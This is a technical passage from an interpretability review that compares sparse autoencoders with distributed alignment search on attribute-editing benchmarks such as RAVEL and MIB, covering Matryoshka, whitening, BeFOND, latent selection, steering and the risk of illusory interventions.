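City latents increase the loss for the same reason. In the earlier example, 5,000 cities share 236 attribute values, so suppose the smallest prefix has 236 latents. A prefix of attribute latents reconstructs every city if three can be active at once. A prefix of city latents reconstructs only 236 cities and leaves a squared error of 3 on each of the rest, an average of 2.86 over all cities if they are equally common. Adding a Paris latent later in the dictionary also increases the loss. If it fires together with the latents for France, Europe and French, the full reconstruction counts those attributes twice, and if it replaces them, the prefix can no longer reconstruct Paris.

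In both cases, it is the squared error that discourages bundling. So a gain from Matryoshka training would be evidence against limiting the number of active latents in a way that treats them all alike, rather than against reconstruction as a goal.

### SAEBench's version of RAVEL

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven types for *SAEBench* and compared them on eight metrics. SAEs of the same model, layer, width and type differed only in sparsity, and all were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The comparison is therefore much better controlled than one between published dictionaries.

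Its RAVEL metric covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. For each attribute, a learned mask selects latents to copy from the source entity's last token. The mask is trained on 7,000 examples, half rewarding Cause and half rewarding Isolation. The final score is the disentangle score on 3,000 test examples. As an upper reference, Karvonen and colleagues trained multi-task DAS together with a mask. This combination scored 0.87, after training for ten epochs rather than two because it has more parameters.

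Unlike MIB, SAEBench doesn't add the SAE's reconstruction error back after a swap. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding it back often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. That is as large as some of the gaps between SAE latents and neurons in MIB, so the restored error may be part of why SAEs score below neurons there.

Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on RAVEL at a width of 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40 to 200, but they reconstructed slightly worse than most of the other SAE types at the same sparsity. When L0 was below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best, followed by top-k, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka and standard ReLU SAEs. The standard ReLU SAE also scored lowest on RAVEL.

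Matryoshka's advantage may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries, according to a March 2025 update by Karvonen and colleagues to the online post that accompanies the benchmark. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the other sparse autoencoders. RAVEL scores generally rose with L0 and were best above 400, well outside the range that researchers normally use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active latents forces several concepts into fewer of them. If so, nesting helps most where that limit does the most harm, which again points to sparsity as a cause.

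Later studies that ran this metric on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B give a sense of the size of the gap:

| Dictionary | Latents | Training tokens | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 65,000 | 8 billion | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.706 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 524,000 | 8 billion | – | – | 0.756 |
| BatchTopK, whitened activations | 524,000 | 50 million | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.748 |
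| BeFOND, whitened activations | 16,000 | 50 million | – | – | 0.786 |
| BeFOND, whitened activations | 524,000 | 50 million | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.827 |

The first row comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and the others from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026). The Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents scores 16 points below the skyline, with similar losses in Cause and Isolation. Its dictionary therefore doesn't seem to simply lack the attributes, or to contain only whole entities.

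Reducing absorption doesn't by itself improve editing. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for latents that behave inconsistently across samples. BatchTopK SAEs trained with it had less absorption and feature splitting than plain ones, but about the same RAVEL score. So Matryoshka's advantage on RAVEL may come from something else, such as broader latents early in the dictionary. It's also possible that the absorption test, which uses the first letters of words, doesn't reflect absorption among attributes of cities.

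### Choosing latents by their effect on the loss

A gradient can show which latents matter to the model's predictions without replacing squared error. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, score latent $j$ on each token by

$$\big|\,z_j\; g^\top d_j\,\big|$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation, and $d_j$ is the latent's direction at unit length. For small strengths, this estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were removed. They take each latent's 99th percentile over many tokens, so a latent can score highly by mattering a great deal on a few tokens.

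One method starts from a Matryoshka SAE, keeps the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, and trains a new SAE in which this core contributes to every prefix. The core keeps its encoder directions, which largely determine what the latents respond to, and everything else is reinitialized. After seven such rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections. New dictionaries built around these latents scored better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench metrics, particularly absorption and RAVEL.

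This mildly supports the idea that squared error overlooks what matters in the model. The final dictionaries still minimise squared error, but they start with detectors for directions that the model's loss is sensitive to. The result could also be due to the core's exemption from the sparsity limit in the main version, which allows more latents to be active, because RAVEL scores tend to rise with L0. Martin-Linares and Ling also trained a version with the limit applied to the core and saw similar overall trends, so the exemption probably doesn't fully explain the result.

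The gradient's contribution is less clear. Training drove the activity of a random core of the same size towards zero, while the gradient-selected core stayed in use, which shows that the selected directions are useful for reconstruction. But a core chosen by activation strength alone might be just as useful. Comparing its RAVEL score with that of the gradient-selected core would show what the gradient adds.

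### Giving every direction the same variance

Full whitening, which gives every principal component the same variance, is a more direct way to stop squared error from favouring some directions. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the squared error after whitening is

$$(h - \hat h)^\top C^{-1} (h - \hat h)$$

Whitening rescales activations so that every principal component has the same variance. Leaving out a component then adds the same reconstruction error whether its original variance was large or small. If sparse autoencoders miss the attributes because high-variance directions dominate the reconstruction loss, whitening should help a lot. Delisle and Tan found that partial whitening changed little in Gemma-2-2B, but they didn't measure attribute editing.

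Vafaii and colleagues trained all their own dictionaries on whitened activations. Their BatchTopK SAE scored 0.748, slightly below Gemma Scope's 0.756, and they didn't whiten the activations for Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope was trained on 160 times as many tokens, which could hide some benefit from whitening. But Karvonen and colleagues found that many SAEBench metrics reach most of their final value by 50 million tokens, at least in dictionaries with 16,000 latents. A large benefit from whitening alone therefore seems unlikely.

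BatchTopK, rather than Matryoshka, had the best RAVEL score among the ordinary encoder-based SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues trained with 524,000 latents. The ranking in SAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs did well, may therefore depend on width, preprocessing or length of training.

BeFOND scored best. It differs from an ordinary SAE in how it finds the active latents and how it learns their directions. It finds the active latents by adjusting its estimates over several steps, rather than using a one-pass encoder. When two latents overlap and one explains part of the activation, the evidence for the other goes down. Vafaii and colleagues prove that an encoder which reads each latent from a single projection of the input can't generally compute the exact probability that an overlapping feature is present. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU, and BatchTopK once its threshold is fixed, but not top-k,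 where each latent competes with all the others on the same input. This might partly explain why top-k recovered features that BatchTopK missed in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test.

BeFOND's learning rule compensates for the slower learning of rare features. Under plain gradient descent, the learned direction for an isolated feature converges at a rate proportional to $\rho$, the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active. A feature active 1% of the time therefore takes 50 times as long to learn as one active 50% of the time, even if the dictionary that minimises the loss contains both. BeFOND divides out this factor, which makes the rates equal under idealised conditions. Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, removes only part of the difference. Rare variables may therefore be missing because SAEs learn them slowly, not because the objective gives them too little weight.

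BeFOND still learns by reconstructing unlabelled activations. Its loss combines squared error, weighted by a learned noise level for each coordinate, with a penalty for departing from each latent's usual firing rate. It closes about 65% of the gap between BatchTopK and the supervised skyline of Karvonen and colleagues, and raises both Cause and Isolation by about 8 points. Whitening can't explain the improvement over BatchTopK, which had the same whitened activations. If the result holds beyond this one layer, it is strong evidence that much of sparse autoencoders' shortfall against DAS doesn't come from the reconstruction objective.

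The experiment doesn't show why BeFOND and BatchTopK score differently, because their inference, learning rules and penalties all differ. Finding latents in several steps isn't sufficient by itself, since another iterative method that learned its directions with Adam scored only 0.685.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

The objective has two parts that experiments can vary separately: the measure of accuracy and the structure of the dictionary. Crossing them gives four kinds of SAE:

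| Measure of accuracy | Single dictionary | Nested dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the activation | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| Change in the model's output | End-to-end BatchTopK | End-to-end Matryoshka |

If squared error makes dictionaries omit causal variables, the SAEs in the bottom row should have higher Cause scores than those above them. If the usual form of sparsity makes dictionaries bundle variables, the nested SAEs should have higher Isolation scores than the single ones. All four SAEs need the same width, L0 and training data, and the same kind of mask for selecting latents. Testing neurons and DAS at the same layer would show how much separation is possible.

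SAEBench comes close to this design for the top row, but none of the studies discussed here compares the rows. Braun and colleagues changed the measure of accuracy but didn't test attribute editing. Chaudhary and Geiger tested it, but on dictionaries that differed in many other ways.

How the test handles reconstruction error would matter more than usual, because an end-to-end SAE can leave a very large error. If the researcher adds the error back, the edited activation keeps much of the information about the base city, and the swap changes $h$, although training only evaluated the model's output at $\hat h$. If the researcher leaves the error out, the test also measures the effect of whatever the dictionary lost. Reporting both results would show how much they depend on this choice.

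The test would also need many repetitions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reran RAVEL five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. A difference between two single runs had to reach 0.004 to be reliable for the disentangle score and 0.075 for Cause. The disentangle score is the average of Cause and Isolation, so changes in the mask between runs must mostly have raised one while lowering the other. Retraining the SAE would add more variation. A single comparison could therefore fail to detect a 0.05 improvement in Cause from a new loss.

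## Experiments that change the supervision and the selection of features

The main alternative to the mismatch claim is that DAS scores higher than sparse autoencoders because it trains on labelled swaps like those used in the benchmarks. If so, replacing squared error with another objective that uses no labels would not close the gap.

Mueller and colleagues find DAS's lead unsurprising because it is the only method in their benchmark that learns its features with supervision. They use its scores as an upper reference point for the unsupervised methods.

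Masks over neurons or latents can train on the same labels as DAS, but DAS can fit them much more closely because it has far more trainable values. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so a neuron mask has 2,304 trainable values. For a city attribute, DAS learns 288 directions of 2,304 numbers each, or about 660,000 values, though these can't all vary freely because the directions must be perpendicular.

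### Dividing the gap

The neuron baseline roughly shows how large a gap can arise without any SAE training. The table lists how many points SAE latents and neurons score below DAS on Gemma-2-2B. These differences are calculated from Mueller and colleagues' rounded results, so each could be off by up to a point.

| Variable | SAE, layer average | Neurons, layer average | SAE, best layer | Neurons, best layer |
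|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 11 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Country | 8 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Language | 9 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Answer position, colours | 26 | 14 | 28 | 9 |
| Answer position, science | 22 | 13 | 18 | 8 |

On continent, SAE latents average 11 points below DAS and neurons average 9 points below it. SAE training can't have caused the neurons' shortfall, because neurons are the model's own coordinates and their score doesn't depend on an SAE. SAE latents average only 2 points below neurons. The neurons' shortfall from DAS is half the SAE's on country, almost nine tenths of it on language, and a little over half on position.

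The neurons' 9-point gap shows that a gap of this size can arise without an SAE, but it doesn't show that only labels can close it. Two methods can fall short by similar amounts for different reasons. Suppose neurons do badly on continent because each neuron mixes continent with country, while the SAE does badly because its latents represent whole cities. An objective that replaced the city latents with attribute latents could then recover all 11 points, not just 2. BeFOND, the SAE variant that Vafaii and colleagues trained without labels, closed about 65% of a similar gap.

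The other 2 points also include the effects of the sparsity limit, of the reconstruction error that stays in place during a swap, and of training a mask over many more units, so they don't measure the effect of squared error alone either.

The share of the gap to DAS that exists without an SAE also depends heavily on the layer, and no single percentage describes it. At the best layer for country, neurons nearly match DAS, while the SAE scores 11 points below DAS and 9 below neurons. At the best layers for continent and language, neurons score slightly below the SAE. Averages for Llama-3.1-8B vary too. On the position of the answer to science questions, the SAE is 19 points below DAS and neurons are only 5 below.

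### Rebuilding a DAS swap from SAE latents

A more direct way to test the rival explanation is to keep the SAE fixed and give the search for latents the same supervision as DAS. Two papers from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 do this with a procedure called causal sparse distillation (CSD). *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* introduces it as a test of existing dictionaries, and *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* examines when it succeeds. It works as follows:

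1. Use DAS to find a subspace for the variable at one place in the model, and check that swapping this subspace works.
2. Take a pretrained SAE for the same place and leave its dictionary unchanged.
3. Search for a swap that uses only a small number $K$ of latents and has the same effect as the DAS swap.
4. Compare the success of the two swaps, which gives the share of DAS's effect that the latents recover.
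5. Repeat the comparison with $K$ random latents.

If a few chosen latents recover most of the effect and random ones don't, the dictionary contains the variable in a compact form. A low benchmark score for that SAE would then be due to poor selection of latents. If the best few latents recover little, either the dictionary doesn't capture the variable or the variable needs more latents than the procedure allows.

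The first paper tests the procedure on 16 synthetic settings in which the correct latents are known. Some settings include distractors, which are latents whose activity correlates with that of the correct ones. In the distractor test, CSD with an L1 penalty chose exactly the correct latents (F1 of 1.00). A learned binary mask failed, and so did selection by the difference between average activations. MIB uses learned masks to select SAE latents, so part of the SAEs' shortfall there may come from the selection method. However, MIB also selects neurons with masks, so they have the same limitation.

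On Gemma and Qwen models, two properties of the dictionary predict how much of the DAS effect the latents recover. One is the cosine similarity between the DAS subspace and the subspace spanned by the top $K$ latents' directions. The other is the stable rank of the decoder, which measures how evenly a set of directions spreads out. For a matrix $D$ of directions it is

$$\text{stable rank}(D) = \frac{\lVert D\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D\rVert_2^2}$$

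The numerator is the sum of all squared entries, and the denominator is the largest squared length to which $D$ can stretch a unit vector. Ten perpendicular unit directions have a stable rank of 10, while ten copies of one direction have a stable rank of 1.

These two numbers predicted recovery with an $R^2$ of 0.89 when the researchers predicted each case from all the others, and 0.80 when they held out one whole model at a time. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Model size alone gave −2.00, or three times the squared error of guessing the average. In one 27-billion-parameter model, DAS found a working subspace that a few latents could not reproduce.

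Part of this result is expected, because if the latents' directions already cover the DAS subspace, swapping the latents should have a similar effect to swapping the subspace. But the result also suggests that recovery depends on the particular dictionary and variable. Training on squared error may lose only some causal variables, which makes it hard to defend a version of the mismatch claim in which the objective always fails.

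The positive cases came from multiple-choice questions, where the chosen latents recovered much of the DAS effect and random latents didn't. In MIB, by contrast, SAEs did especially badly on the position of the answer. If the dictionaries and variables are comparable, supervision that selects the right latents can recover information that the masks in MIB missed. The comparison is loose, though, because multiple-choice questions involve both the position and the letter of the answer, and a dictionary may represent one more cleanly than the other.

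On RAVEL, latents also recovered much of the DAS effect in some cases, but random latents did just as well. One possible reason is that a swap gets credit on RAVEL for leaving answers unchanged. Gemma's average DAS score on country was 57%, and doing nothing would score about 50%, which is 88% of the DAS score. If recovery is a ratio of such scores, it can be high even when the latents don't change the country at all. Korznikov and colleagues raised a similar doubt when their partly random dictionaries matched trained ones on RAVEL. A high recovery score for a city attribute is therefore evidence that the dictionary has latents for it only if the same number of random latents scores much lower.

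### Choosing better latents for steering

Research on steering also shows that selection matters. *AxBench* (2025) tests whether a method can make a model write about a given concept, such as baseball, while still following an unrelated instruction. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, which Mueller and colleagues cite as consistent with their own results. Asking the model to include the concept worked much better than steering with an SAE.

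A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. A method that repeats a concept word such as "baseball" until the text is unreadable therefore scores poorly.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs. They used public Gemma Scope SAEs for two layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 131,000 latents each, and changed how they chose and labelled the latents without retraining the SAEs. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic, and looked for latents that fired often on posts with a given tag and seldom on others. They discarded tags that appeared fewer than 50 times and latents that had little influence on the model's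 output, then kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag.

To steer with latent $f$, they set its strength to a chosen value $\alpha$ on every token and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. Because the error cancels out, the edited activation is

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

Information lost in reconstruction therefore can't explain a poor result. The value of $\alpha$ was also tuned separately for each latent, while *AxBench* used one value for all latents.

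With these changes, SAE steering on several forums came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a model, but still did worse than prompting. The SAEs were trained with the usual squared-error loss and a sparsity term, so something else must have caused much of their earlier shortfall in steering. Selection contributed to the improvement, since the latents Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than randomly chosen ones even with the original automatic labels and without the check on the latents' influence on the output.

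SAEs with about 10 active latents per token steered about as well as less sparse ones, so a tight sparsity limit is unlikely to explain poor steering. However, steering with one latent is a much easier test of an SAE than separating several attributes.

This result is limited because the procedure selects concepts as well as latents. Keeping the 50 best matches shows only that an SAE has some latents that steer well, but a researcher who wants to change a city's continent can't switch to a variable that the dictionary represents better. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that their minimum of 50 posts per tag may favour popular topics, which reconstruction loss is more likely to turn into latents. If so, the procedure partly avoids the omissions that the mismatch claim predicts.

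Steering is also a poor test of whether a latent isolates a variable. Suppose an SAE has a latent for Paris but none for France. Turning up the Paris latent should produce text that mentions France, and a judge looking for France could give it the top score. The score would not drop if the text also mentioned the French language and the Eiffel Tower, as long as it was fluent and followed the instruction. In an attribute-editing test, the same latent would fail on Isolation. Mueller, Lee and colleagues found this kind of spillover even with latents that acted on separate subspaces.

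Steering also sets latents to much less natural values than an interchange intervention does. Jørgensen and Hansen tried strengths from 100 to 575 and applied them to every token. A latent can have a strong effect at such values but little effect at the values it normally takes.

*Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* makes the same distinction about a steering method inspired by DAS. The method aims to find directions useful for steering, while DAS assumes an explicit algorithm and tries to locate its variables. So the *AxBench* results and the reply mostly concern how well people can use SAEs to influence text. They support the view that selection matters, but they are weak evidence for or against the idea that dictionaries bundle attributes.

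### When a swap succeeds for the wrong reason

The gap between SAEs and DAS is a fair measure of what SAEs miss only if DAS finds variables that the model uses. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned of an "interpretability illusion", in which a swap produces the predicted answer through a direction that normally carries no information about the variable.

A small example shows how it can happen. Let $a$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit directions in the activation. Direction $a$ has different values for Paris and Tokyo, but later layers ignore it. Direction $c$ affects the answer, but it has the same value for both cities. Swapping either direction alone does nothing, because later layers ignore $a$ and the swap doesn't change $c$. Now let DAS choose the direction halfway between them, $v = (a+c)/\sqrt{2}$. If the two activations differ by $\Delta$ along $a$, the swap gives

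$$h' = h_b + v\,v^\top(h_s - h_b) = h_b + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,(a + c)$$

The swap now moves the activation by $\Delta/2$ along $c$, which can change the answer. DAS rewards any direction whose swap produces the right answer, so training can converge on $v$ even though the model never uses $v$ to distinguish the cities. Swapping the whole plane that contains $a$ and $c$ would again have no effect, because it would copy the actual value along each direction.

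Neurons and SAE latents can cause the same problem if one of them points between $a$ and $c$. But a mask can only choose among existing directions, while DAS can rotate its directions until it finds one that works, so illusions are more likely to raise DAS's score than the scores of the methods it is compared with.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this argument in a reply. They showed that explanations a researcher would consider correct can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, and they argued that the illusions found in practice were artifacts of how the earlier study had trained and evaluated its subspaces. Finding a component that later layers ignore is not enough to reject a subspace, because a real variable can easily have one. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the output is sensitive mainly to a small fraction of the possible directions, so most directions have a large component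 outside that fraction.

A more useful check is to remove the ignored component and repeat the swap. In the example above, this leaves only $c$, and the effect disappears. If the variable is real, the remaining component should differ between the two texts, and swapping it should still have an effect.

In Llama2-7B, multi-task DAS separated attributes of cities that were absent from its training data, which rules out simple memorisation of those cities. It doesn't rule out an illusion, because a direction like $v$ could work for new cities too. A control on an untrained network, like the one Geiger and colleagues ran, would help test for this. The evidence here doesn't show that illusions explain much of DAS's lead, but the possibility is a reason not to attribute the whole lead to things the SAE failed to find.

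### A moving upper reference

Supervised methods can also do better than DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which researchers submitted new methods to MIB. Hirlimann and colleagues entered two extensions of DAS in its part on causal variables. One passes the swapped features through a small neural network during training. The other, called the orthogonal method, uses only the function tanh, which squeezes large values towards 1 or −1.

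The next table compares the orthogonal method with the earlier methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using scores averaged over layers. The network version scored within a point of the orthogonal method on all three attributes.

| Units | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal method | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| SAE latents | 64 | 50 | 55 |

On country, the SAE is 8 points below DAS and 20 points below the new method. The dictionary is the same in both comparisons, so the gap depends partly on how good the supervised search is. The SAE's 3-point shortfall against neurons is a steadier measure of what is wrong with SAEs, because it doesn't grow when someone improves DAS.

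More flexible methods may also find variables that the model doesn't have. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues on this problem. Suppose a map turns each activation into one value for "carry" and another for everything else. After we swap the carry, the map's inverse turns the new pair of values back into an activation. If the map can be any invertible function, its inverse can return an activation for which the model already gives the predicted answer. Every swap would then succeed even if the model never computes a carry, because the map does the arithmetic.

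A rotation like the one in DAS can't do this as easily, because it is linear and can't store a separate result for each pair. The methods in the competition are somewhere in between. One uses a small network, but only during training, which may limit the problem, and the simpler method did about as well. Arad and colleagues still call for more controls to check that the variables are in the model rather than in the method.

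*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of such a false success. The method uses a second neural network, which reads a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's activations on the base and source texts. This network then chooses which tokens to swap and which 128-dimensional subspace to use. In ordinary DAS, a researcher chooses the tokens, and the method learns one fixed subspace for each variable.

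Without a safeguard, the second network could get perfect Cause and Isolation scores without separating any attributes. It could check whether the base prompt asks about the target attribute, swap a token that changes the answer if so, and leave the activation alone otherwise. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the part of the base prompt that names the attribute. They also required each source token to match at most one base token during testing, because a network that can blend many tokens could score highly without identifying a clear location for the variable.

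Even with these safeguards, HyperDAS sometimes reads and writes a variable in different places. For names with three tokens, it usually took the attribute from the last token of the source name but inserted it at the second-last token of the base name. If the method had found where the model stores the attribute, one would expect it to use the same position in both. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained a symmetric version that treats the two texts alike. The disentangle scores on Llama-3-8B, calculated from their Cause and Isolation results, are:

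| Entity type | Multi-task DAS | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 67 | 82 | 84 |
| Nobel laureate | 75 | 75 | 74 |
| Occupation | 69 | 75 | 68 |
| Physical object | 91 | 95 | 96 |
| Verb | 77 | 96 | 63 |
| Average | 76 | 85 | 77 |

Requiring HyperDAS to read and write at the same tokens removes nearly all of its average advantage over DAS, and most of that drop comes from verbs. The advantage remains for cities, so there it probably doesn't come from reading and writing at different tokens. A city's attributes may therefore be easier to separate than the results of DAS at a single fixed token suggest, and the SAE's true shortfall may be larger than the gap between its score and that of DAS.

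HyperDAS still has more freedom than the other methods, because its subspace can change with each pair of texts, while a mask over SAE latents has to work for every pair. The subspaces HyperDAS chose for the same attribute were more alike than those for different attributes, which is some evidence that they reflect a shared variable. But a fairer comparison would let a similar network choose SAE latents separately for each pair. If the SAE then came close to HyperDAS, the use of one mask for every pair would explain much of the gap.

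### Variables that need several latents, or don't exist

Better supervision and selection may not be enough for some variables. Suppose a variable can point anywhere in a two-dimensional plane and only one latent may be active at a time. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, the error can be as large as $\sin(\pi/n)$ of the variable's length, so keeping it below 10% takes 32 latents. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If two latents may be active, four are enough to represent the whole plane exactly, so the problem comes from the sparsity limit and not from squared error. Other variables may not exist in the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the orthogonal method from the competition beat DAS by 9 to 12 points on city attributes, but scored 53% on the carry in addition, against 54% for DAS. This slightly favours Mueller and colleagues' suggestion that the model has no carry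 variable, although the model could also store it in a form that neither method can find.
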